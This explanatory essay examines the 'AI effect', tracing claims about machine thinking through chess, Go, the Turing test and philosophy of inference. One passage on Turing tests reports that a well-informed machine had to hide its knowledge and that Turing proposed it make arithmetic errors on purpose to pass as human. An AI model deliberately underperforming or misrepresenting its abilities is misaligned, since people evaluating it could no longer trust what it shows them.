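# What counts as reasoning as machines improve, and the charge that critics keep moving the goalposts

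## The claim that the standard for machine reasoning keeps rising

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what seems to take intelligence in people. One of its early goals was a program that could do algebra and calculus with symbols, including factoring polynomials, differentiating and integrating. Researchers made so much progress that the work moved out of AI. According to O'Toole's *Quote* (2024), an inquiry into the origins of a well-known saying about AI, symbolic mathematics became part of algorithm design and analysis. Few people today would say that a computer is thinking when it finds an integral.

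For more than fifty years, some people have complained that whenever a machine does something people thought needed intelligence, they decide that the task never did. In the 2020s the complaint has centered on reasoning. Programs now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Some observers say the programs only match patterns, and others answer that these critics keep moving the goalposts. Whether they do depends partly on the history and partly on what makes a change of standard fair.

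The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Anyone can observe this tendency without deciding whether the people who show it are wrong. Moving the goalposts, by contrast, means changing a criterion (a condition that is supposed to settle whether a system reasons) after a machine has met it, in order to keep a conclusion and without an independent reason for the change. To support this accusation, the accuser has to show that a particular person or group held the criterion, that a machine met it, and that they then changed it only to keep their conclusion.

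Symbolic mathematics is an example of the AI effect but not of moved goalposts. On O'Toole's account, people who study algorithms took up the problem once it was solved, and nobody rewrote a definition to deny a machine credit. Chuck Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same process to HPCwire (2000), saying that once researchers understand something, it spins off and becomes its own field. Much popular writing ignores the difference. Prospect, for instance, defines the AI effect as a repeated moving of the conceptual goalposts, which makes the accusation part of the term's meaning.

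### Where the sayings come from

The idea behind this claim dates back at least to the 1940s. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a solution to chess would force people either to admit the possibility of mechanized thinking or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking. The collection *ai history in quotes* reprints Shannon's passage.

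The earliest known version of the slogan dates from 1970 and was printed in 1971, according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, which relies on O'Toole's research. In that version, the computer scientist Bertram Raphael called AI "a collective name for problems" that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. The most famous version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", appeared in 1979 in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he attributed it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his online *CV*, Tesler dated the remark to about 1970 and corrected the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

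The date and the correction rest on Tesler's own recollection, and the earliest printing of his preferred wording on O'Toole's list is from 2017. The difference between the versions still matters, because Tesler's wording is about intelligence itself. The misquotation, like Raphael's remark, is about what a research field's label covers, and it is nearly harmless because a field that works on unsolved problems will naturally drop the solved ones.

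Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, wrote two passages that are easily confused. In 1979 she wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said "but that's not thinking". Her phrase "odd paradox" appears on page 423 of the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, so it probably comes from the 30,000-word afterword she added to the original text (McCorduck, 2004). The paradox was that practical AI programs disappeared into whatever line of business found them useful and became "silent partners" there. This is Thorpe's spinning off, described by someone who regrets the loss. Only the 1979 passage is about critics who deny that a machine thinks.

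Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a different version of the idea in a 2002 interview with *Wired*. Every time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, he said, "it stops being magical", and people conclude that it was just a computation. In this version, people change their minds when the machine is explained, so it could succeed for years and keep its reputation for intelligence as long as nobody knew how it worked. Another line, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually credited to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The earliest attribution to him that O'Toole could find dates from October 2011, after his death.

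Most of these lines come from people who built AI systems or wrote about them with sympathy. They are good evidence that researchers felt denied due credit, but weak evidence about the critics, because none of them compares what a named critic said before and after a success. The standard can appear to rise because different critics are speaking at different times. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, a philosophical defence of machine intelligence, goes further than McCorduck and holds that the denial always comes after the success and never before it. Supporting that claim would require dated statements, and a single critic who had said in advance that a given task would prove nothing would refute it.

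### The opposite error

People also make the reverse mistake, and the standard example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum introduced in 1966. It imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article by a linguist who is sceptical of the whole field, describes how simple its rules were. Some swapped "I" and "you" and put a stock phrase in front, so "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to keywords, so if the user typed "everybody", the program could ask who in particular the user was thinking of. A therapist was a shrewd choice because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world.

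Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) opens by describing the AI effect. Once someone explains a program in plain language, he wrote, its magic crumbles. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and he was right, because a handful of substitution rules does not understand anyone. The AI effect can therefore lead people to a correct conclusion.

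Many users of Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA continued to see it as intelligent after learning how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. Psychologists discussed using it to widen access to therapy. Users still felt intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum had explained its workings to them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because its output resembles what an understanding person would write became known as the ELIZA effect. The story about the secretary is weaker evidence of this effect than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected that the secretary may simply have needed an outlet for her feelings. The secretary could also have wanted privacy while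 knowing that the program did not understand her.

Bender explains the effect with an idea from linguistics. Readers infer what the writer was trying to convey, given what the writer knows and believes, because the words alone do not supply the meaning. To do this, they have to imagine a mind behind the text. The habit works well with human authors, but readers also do it automatically when a mechanical process produced the text.

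Bender thinks the ELIZA effect explains much of the public's response to today's chatbots. Krašovec thinks almost the reverse, that the ELIZA effect flourished while programs were weak and the AI effect has taken over now that they are strong. They discuss much the same systems and differ mainly because they disagree about the machines themselves. Calling a reaction too generous (the ELIZA effect) or too grudging (the AI effect) requires a prior view of how much credit the system deserves, so neither label can serve as an argument about whether the system reasons.

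### The systems in dispute

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the values slightly so that the piece that really came next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this across an enormous quantity of text. To answer a question, the finished model predicts a next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. Companies usually train the model further to make it useful, partly on people's ratings of its answers.

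A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually give the model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the ways of writing that lead to correct ones. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68 before answering 408. The model predicts each step from the text so far, so it can use earlier results much as a person uses scratch paper. The term "reasoning model" refers to this training and doesn't settle whether the model reasons or whether the steps it writes produced its answer.

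Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several hundred mathematics problems with known answers and give one point for each correct solution. Eventually scores become so high that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another, which is called saturation, and researchers then write a harder one. Often they are only making it possible to compare systems again, as a teacher does by writing a harder exam after the whole class gets full marks, though from outside this can look like moving the goalposts again.

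It is harder to say what a high score is evidence of. Bender argues that claims about a model's abilities extrapolate from a finite set of test questions, and that they remain unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. Her rival hypothesis for "reasoning" is that the model reproduces the distribution of words in text and the people who test it interpret the result as reasoning. Part of this objection would also apply to school exams, which are finite too and which people trust without a complete theory of the pupil's brain. They trust exams because long experience with human beings has shown what tends to go along with a good mark, whereas they have had little time to learn this about language models.

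### Three explanations for a rising standard

If the standard does tend to rise after a machine succeeds, one possible reason is that words like "thinking" were ambiguous from the start. When asked whether smart computers really think, McCorduck answered no for anyone who insists that thinking can happen only inside a human skull, and yes for anyone who counts making difficult judgements and acting on them. Two people who hold these views can use the same word for years and not notice that they disagree until a machine satisfies one meaning but not the other, even though neither has changed position. If this explanation is right, the disagreement should be visible in what people wrote before the machine succeeded, and each writer's usage should stay much the same afterwards.

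Another possibility is that the machines' success showed the test to be a poor proxy. A proxy is a task that people use as indirect evidence of an ability they cannot observe directly. Bender, who is sceptical of large claims for AI, accepts that in 1950 an open-ended conversation with a machine would have seemed a very good proxy for thinking. ELIZA then showed that a program could keep up a certain kind of conversation with a few rules. People who can converse also have memory, knowledge and judgement, but a machine may converse without them. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, argues more generally that machines accomplish a great deal without any genuine intelligence. On this account, critics were right to drop the test once they learned that it was a poor proxy. They should then be able to say what shortcut the machine used, and the machine should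 fail on tasks where that shortcut doesn't help.

The last explanation, and the one the accusers have in mind, is that people protect a conclusion they want. Tesler himself wrote that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Because he included animals, his explanation can also be checked outside computing. According to Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* in Scientific American, Hofstadter has similarly argued that people demote a task to a mere mechanical ability to preserve human distinction. Krašovec instead proposes that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, feel sure that a machine has none, and escape the conflict by denying that it is intelligent at all. If such motives are at work, people can be expected to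 favor new criteria that machines still cannot meet, and to be reluctant to apply those criteria to one another.

People can also want machines to count as reasoning. Bender points to the companies and investors who gain when the public mistakes fluent text for thought. The explanations are compatible, since a critic may find a real flaw in a test and also be relieved to have found it.

### What depends on the answer

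Judging whether a model reasons is in practice a way of predicting how it will handle new problems. A model that worked out an answer by a method that carries over should succeed on other problems, possibly in areas where nobody has tested it, while one that relied on a problem's likeness to earlier examples is likely to struggle with unfamiliar ones. Forecasters, regulators and ordinary users all rely on some prediction of this kind.

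Giving machines too much credit leads people to hand them decisions they cannot make well. Weizenbaum warned in 1976 against letting computers make judicial and psychiatric decisions merely because they could produce output that looked like a decision. Research that Bender cites found that most writing on AI ethics and most proposed regulation assume AI works as its makers claim, and that this assumption is generally unsupported. Giving machines too little credit does harm that takes longer to appear. A forecaster who discounts each achievement as soon as a machine manages it will see no progress, and a government that relies on the forecast will prepare safeguards for weaker systems than the ones it gets.

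The question has come up in at least one contract. Scientific American reported that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on October 28, 2025, to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until that point. OpenAI's charter defines the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention reasoning, but a panel would still have to decide, after the system existed, which work to test and how large a margin to require.

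## What people said before and after machines succeeded: chess, Go and the Turing test

Chess is the usual example of a standard that people dropped as soon as a machine met it. In the common telling, everyone thought good chess took intelligence until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and then decided it took only calculation. Several of the people involved recorded their views both before and after, so readers can check the story one person at a time. The board game Go and the Turing test allow a similar check, though with fewer people.

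### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. David Levy, an International Master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in the next ten years, and he won the bet. In 1984 a panel of experts disagreed about whether a computer would ever defeat the top player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

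Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder claim near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone, and answered no. Any program that good, he wrote, would be one "of general intelligence", as temperamental as a person, and it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even at the time. But the claim at least gave a definite criterion, that a machine able to beat everyone at chess has general intelligence.

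Deep Blue met the first half of that condition but not the second. A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possibilities. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and gives each position a score. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, to find the first move that leads to the best result.

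Deep Blue used 480 purpose-built chips, as its designers explain in Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), *Deep Blue*. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to other processors, which searched a little further, and the chips searched the last few levels. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second. It scored positions with a formula covering about 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure.

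Deep Blue's method is often called brute force, but it also used a good deal of chess knowledge that people had put into the machine. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every sequence of about twelve single moves, six by each side. It also followed some lines much further, mainly those in which one move forced the next. To make this possible, the designers accepted a uniform search about two moves shallower, because strong human players can see further along such lines than any uniform search could reach. Between the 1996 and 1997 matches they spent most of their time on the scoring formula, adding features to fix weaknesses that Kasparov and a grandmaster sparring partner had exposed.

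The most useful statements about Deep Blue date from February 1996, when it won the first game of an earlier match and Kasparov recovered to win 4–2. A New York Times reporter asked several scholars what the game meant, and The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reprints part of the article. Simon, who had helped set the standard in 1958, kept to it. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," he said. He admitted he had not foreseen how much raw speed would contribute, but he credited the machine with selectivity, meaning that it knew where to look. He may have been generous here. The article describes a program that recognises and discards useless moves, whereas Campbell and colleagues wanted every line searched to a minimum depth as "insurance" against simple errors, and were selective mainly about which lines to extend.

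Hofstadter told the same reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared the machine's way of playing to flying without flapping one's wings. He did change his criterion because of what a machine had done, but he had a good reason. By 1996 a program could beat almost anyone at chess, yet it plainly lacked general intelligence. Davis pointed out that it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate was. Deep Blue therefore showed that the 1979 claim was false, and that conclusion doesn't depend on a wish to protect human dignity.

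His next step is easier to criticise. In 1979 he had ranked chess with music and literature, as creative work with no upper limit to its excellence. In 1996 he demoted chess but not the other two, which he said had emotional depth and required a soul. This was not a new standard, since music and literature had been in the book all along. But he did not explain why a machine that could play chess without thinking could not also compose music without thinking. He also had a stake in the answer, since he said he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer produced art of that quality.

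In a 2013 profile by James Somers, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter was still dismissive: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that it taught nobody how Kasparov understands a chessboard. The following year he told a meeting at Google that his prediction about chess had been "dead wrong". In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation and language models' answers as successive blows to his "core beliefs". He had thought that machines were hundreds of years from anything like a human mind. In 1996 he had given up a criterion without changing his conclusion, but by 2023 he had abandoned the conclusion as well. He still said that current systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but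 he expected that to change very soon.

The philosopher John Searle did not treat chess as a test of intelligence. He told the reporter in 1996 that chess was mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He said that "we will build machines" that play it better than people do, and that this would matter no more than building pocket calculators that add better. In his view, human intelligence required consciousness, and he had argued since 1980, with his Chinese room thought experiment, that running a program was not enough for a mind. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, likewise said that his main point about abstraction would stand even if the next program won. These examples contradict Krašovec's claim that the denial always follows the success, unless the machine's winning one game in a match it lost counts as the success.

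Some of the sharpest criticism of chess computers came from within AI. In a review reposted by SWI-Prolog, John McCarthy, who is credited with one of the slogans about the AI effect, compared the field to a genetics that had spent its time breeding racing fruit flies. He wrote that early chess programs had borrowed features of human play and that later ones abandoned them by "substituting computer power for thought". This is a reasonable ground for dropping chess as a test, because chess was a good proxy for thinking only if a machine had to play somewhat as humans do, and engineers had found another way.

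Kasparov's opinion of chess computers rose and then fell. When a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way", but one did ten months later (Scientific American, 1990). *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (Kasparov, 1996), written after he lost the first game to Deep Blue in 1996, describes the computer's pawn sacrifice as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and calls it his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, however, he compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. By then he knew far more about how it worked, so he is the best example here of Brooks's version of the AI effect, in which a machine stops seeming magical once it is explained.

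Others never treated the quality of the play as evidence for or against reasoning. An essay on Deep Blue in the Washington Examiner says that computers "do not reason" but "simply calculate", whatever they are doing, and almost immediately adds, with amazement, that machines are not supposed to play like this.

### Go

After the first game in 1996, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. Go was a natural choice because a typical position allows around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a scoring formula for it like the one Deep Blue's engineers had written for chess. Strong players often said they judged a position by feel. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, guessed in The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer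 beat humans at Go.

In March 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its successors beat other leading players in 2017, as Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* notes. AlphaGo searched a tree of moves, as Deep Blue did, but it used neural networks to guide the search. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. The networks had learned to do this from records of human games and from games the program played against itself, so nobody had to write down what makes a Go position good.

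If intuition means sizing up a position quickly, without following each line or being able to state a rule, then AlphaGo's networks had something that fits. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the word this way. He says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that to make computers good at chess, "you had to give computers intuition". That describes Deep Blue poorly, but it fits AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo that also learned chess, fairly well. Hofstadter concluded from computer chess that the game needed no thought, while Hinton concluded that it needed intuition, at least partly because their remarks fit different machines.

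Lee Sedol said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a mere machine that calculated probabilities, until he saw a move it played in the second game and decided that the program was creative. Hut, by contrast, was guessing how hard the game would be for a computer, and had not promised to call a winning computer intelligent. Someone whose forecast of this kind fails should make a better one, but need not change their opinion about whether machines think.

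### The Turing test

Of the three cases, only the Turing test came with a criterion for thinking and an explanation of how to apply it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. He accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and fail the game, but he was interested only in what to say if one succeeded.

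People had objected to any such test before Turing published his. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Conversation alone could not show that a machine met these conditions. Turing hoped to win him over with an imaginary oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet by explaining, for example, why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

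Turing also collected what he called arguments from various disabilities, in which a critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that no one will ever make one do some further thing X. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new". These critics were setting new standards before machines had met the earlier ones. Turing also noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things made little impression, because people thought the method "really rather base". He attributed much of the doubt to people's experience of machines that were ugly and useful for only one thing, which led them to assume that all machines must be like that.

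The argument continued for decades, as philosophers imagined machines that converse perfectly but understand nothing, including Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's "Blockhead". *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), cites a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments in the debate.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had been running Turing tests on language models for several years. In a public online version, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games at best, against 66% for real people. Jones and Bergen wrote then that the test had "known limitations as a test of intelligence". In a controlled version the next year, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants judged GPT-4 to be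 human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. Each participant talked to only one partner, so anyone inclined to judge any partner human would have raised GPT-4's score.

The later experiments closed this gap by using three parties, as Turing had proposed. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine 50% of the time. Jones and Bergen fixed their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 23%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations and the newer GPT-5, interrogators picked GPT-5 in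 59% of its games and ELIZA in 17%.

GPT-4.5 needed careful instructions to do this. The first report of the work, Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, prints the prompt, which told the model to play a 19-year-old who used slang and gave short answers. Its share fell to 36% with a plainer prompt, which gave some background facts and said only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen told the university's news service that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what appearing human would take. The researchers do not think the prompt disqualifies the result, since every program needs some instructions. They also suggest that the real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted teenager.

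Turing's own forecast set a lower bar. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. GPT-4.5 cleared that bar overall even with the plainer prompt, which gave it no persona. Interrogators were right about 64% of the time, though the undergraduates among them were right 72% of the time. But ELIZA, a far simpler program, came within seven points of the bar, with interrogators right 77% of the time, which is a strong reason not to treat 70% as a threshold for thinking. Researchers now use a stricter standard of 50%, which they adopted before the models met it.

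The conversations also show why passing the test is weak evidence of reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their choices by citing style and the flow of the conversation. Verdicts based on a witness not knowing something were among the most reliable, so a well-informed machine had to hide what it knew. The test rewarded seeming human over being right from the beginning, and Turing partly anticipated this. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gets it wrong. Turing also suggested that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

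When the models passed, Popular Science headlined its report *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* and called the significance of the result "the really interesting question". Bergen said that the pass "forces us to rethink what it measures", and he thought the test increasingly measured humanlikeness. He and Jones already had reservations about the test, though out of context his remark could sound like a researcher changing its meaning once a machine had passed. They had warned about its limits in 2023, and in 2024 they had reported that style and social manner mattered more than traditional notions of intelligence. The newer data strengthened their reservations.

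Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". They still disagreed about whether machines could think when one passed his test, about 25 years after that date.

### Who changed a standard

The table sets out the people whose earlier and later statements can be compared.

| Person | Before | After |
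|---|---|---|
| Simon, on chess | 1958: a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of intellectual endeavour | 1996: Deep Blue thinks |
| Hofstadter, on chess | 1979: a program that beats everyone will have general intelligence | 1996: chess does not require thought |
| Kasparov, on Deep Blue | 1996: shows a new kind of intelligence | 2017: as intelligent as an alarm clock |
| Lee, on AlphaGo | Before the second game in 2016: merely a machine | Afterwards: creative |
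| Jones and Bergen, on the Turing test | 2023: limited as a test of intelligence | 2026: closer to a test of humanlikeness |

Hofstadter is the only person in the table who stated a criterion and withdrew it after a machine had nearly met it. Kasparov changed his verdict on a machine, but he had never said that a particular move would prove intelligence. The charge of moving the goalposts can apply only to someone who, like Hofstadter, changed a stated criterion, and Hofstadter had an independent reason for the change.

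Much of the apparent retreat over chess comes from reading different people as if they were one. Simon never dismissed chess, and Searle had never shared Simon's view that a program could think. Read together, the 1958 statement and Searle's of 1996 make it look as if experts declared chess the height of intellect and then dismissed it as trivial. The change was in whom the newspapers quoted, or at least in which remark seemed worth repeating.

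Opinion of the Turing test did not reverse in this way. Jefferson rejected the idea behind it before Turing published it, and many philosophers rejected it long before any program came close to passing. A critic who says today that passing proves nothing may be agreeing with these earlier critics.

These people were prominent enough that someone recorded what they said, and reporters tend to keep the striking remarks. Their statements can't show how often ordinary people or less famous researchers quietly changed their minds.

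### A target that became easier

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have moved in the opposite direction. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that the term first meant a machine that could do any task a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field turned to tasks that a person could do at a computer. More recently, some definitions have required only most of the "economically valuable" ones. The article dates the term to the mid-20th century. The ambition is certainly that old, but the term is probably newer, since the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 and it spread in the following decade.

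Each definition requires less of a machine than the one before. A system that wrote software and business reports better than nearly everyone but could not make a cup of coffee would fail the first definition and might pass the last. OpenAI's charter is harder to place in this sequence. Its definition requires systems to outperform people, not just match them, and "economically valuable work" could include plumbing. But it requires only "most" of that work, and it leaves out everything people do without pay.

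Narrowing the definition of AGI affects the argument in much the same way as moving the goalposts. It isn't strictly the same thing, because no machine had met the original definition when people began to narrow it. But it lets a company come closer to announcing AGI without improving its machines, just as a critic can put off admitting that a machine reasons while the machines get better. The slow progress of robotics is a sensible reason for working on a narrower goal first, but not for calling that goal AGI. Science News doesn't name anyone who switched from the broad definition to a narrow one, so here too the change may have come from different people using the same words.

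## What "reasoning" can mean

Definitions of AGI diverged partly because people used the term for different things, and "reasoning" is even more ambiguous. Two people can agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it reasoned. One may be asking only whether the answer followed from the premises, while the other is asking whether the machine had any understanding of why it followed.

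Four cases help to separate the meanings. A pocket calculator multiplies 17 by 24. A student solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by putting the numbers into a memorised formula without knowing why it works. An expert sees at once that the answers to the same equation are 2 and 3. A reasoning model writes several pages of steps and then gives the correct answer to a mathematics problem unlike any in its training data.

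### Conclusions that follow from premises

In the logical sense, to reason is to draw conclusions from premises by a valid rule, one that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The standard example is modus ponens, which goes from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" to "the streets are wet". Where the evidence is uncertain, the premises only have to make the conclusion more probable. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports that the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang cover both cases by calling an inference correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion.

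Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, turns the logical sense into two measurements. Write κ(y | x) for the probability that a language model gives to the continuation y after the text x. For a rule such as modus ponens, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

whenever y follows from x by that rule, where δ is a small number. The model's predictions should also stay nearly the same when someone rewords x without altering its logic, for example by swapping the names in a word problem. Højer measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, and requires it to be no more than a small number ε. The requirement on δ needs some repair, because premises often support several conclusions and a model cannot give each of them a probability close to 1. It would work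 better as a test of whether the model accepts a conclusion that someone puts to it.

All four cases can count as reasoning in this sense. The calculator qualifies most easily, because within its range its circuits do only correct arithmetic. The student's answers follow from the equation because his formula is valid, and the expert's answers follow from it too, however she got them. The model qualifies if its steps are valid, although Højer stresses that nothing in its training guarantees this.

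A system can take a wrong step and still be reasoning. Stoljar and Zhang argue that a language model does not think, because if it did, it would have to be rational, and it would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that irrational thinkers are still thinkers. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong still accepts that the pupil made one.

### Solving new problems

Many people who ask whether a machine can reason want to know whether it can solve an unfamiliar problem in several steps. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, define reasoning similarly, as using one's "own intellectual capacity" to find solutions or work out something new. *Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses the word in a similar way. It holds that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many subjects, and that once they do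 more than parrot their training data, it takes little further argument to show that they infer.

New numbers alone don't make a problem new. The calculator may never have multiplied 17 by 24 before, but its designers fixed the method in advance. Much the same is true of the student, who only has to recognise the type of equation. The expert doesn't qualify either, at least on this occasion, because she took no steps. Only the reasoning model clearly reasons in this sense, so anyone who uses "reasoning" to mean problem-solving will find the sceptics' complaint hard to understand.

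### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Philosophers who study inference often require more than a correct result. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) proposed the taking condition, which says that to infer, a thinker must take "his premises to support his conclusion" and draw the conclusion "because of that fact".

A later paper, Boghossian (2018), *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, explains what the condition is meant to exclude. Whenever a gloomy man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second. Boghossian calls this an association rather than an inference, because the man does not hold the second belief on the basis of the first, and nobody could judge the step as good or bad reasoning.

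The same paper ranks the things people call inference, starting with fully explicit reasoning, in which the thinker asks what follows and knows which principle makes it follow. Below that come quick inferences by adults, then those of children, animals, the visual system and computers. Boghossian counts the inferences of adults and children as reasoning, but not the rest. He excludes machines because nobody holds them responsible for reasoning badly; at most, people blame their designers, builders or users. He says openly that he is stipulating which notion interests him, and he allows that another notion may well suit machines. Someone who says that a calculator infers therefore need not disagree with him about any fact.

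The student meets the taking condition if he believes that the formula and the numbers together give the answer. Boghossian allows for thinkers who see that a conclusion follows without knowing the principle behind it. The expert's case is less clear. Boghossian holds that the taking can be tacit, as when people unlock a phone by a procedure they once learned and no longer think about. If the expert would say "so the answers are 2 and 3", she has probably inferred them, but if the numbers simply came to mind, she may only have remembered them.

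Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) poses a problem for this account. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles adds a premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still refuses Z, so Achilles adds another premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects millions more.

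If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just one more belief, the thinker seems to need a further inference to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion, and this inference needs a taking of its own. The same problem arises if the thinker inferred that the premises support the conclusion, because that inference also needs a taking. Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved. He now answers that in basic cases a thinker has, without inference, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He explains how the taking could then produce the conclusion by comparing it to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The player acts on this general intention without stopping to infer anything.

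The tennis example shows that a general state of mind can guide someone directly. But it also makes the taking state look less necessary, since a rule built into the thinker might guide thought just as directly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential transitions*, hold that the core of inference is a transition between mental representations with sentence-like structure, guided by a rule in the system's architecture. The thinker doesn't need an opinion about the rule. Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, concluded that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that the condition may be coherent but argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

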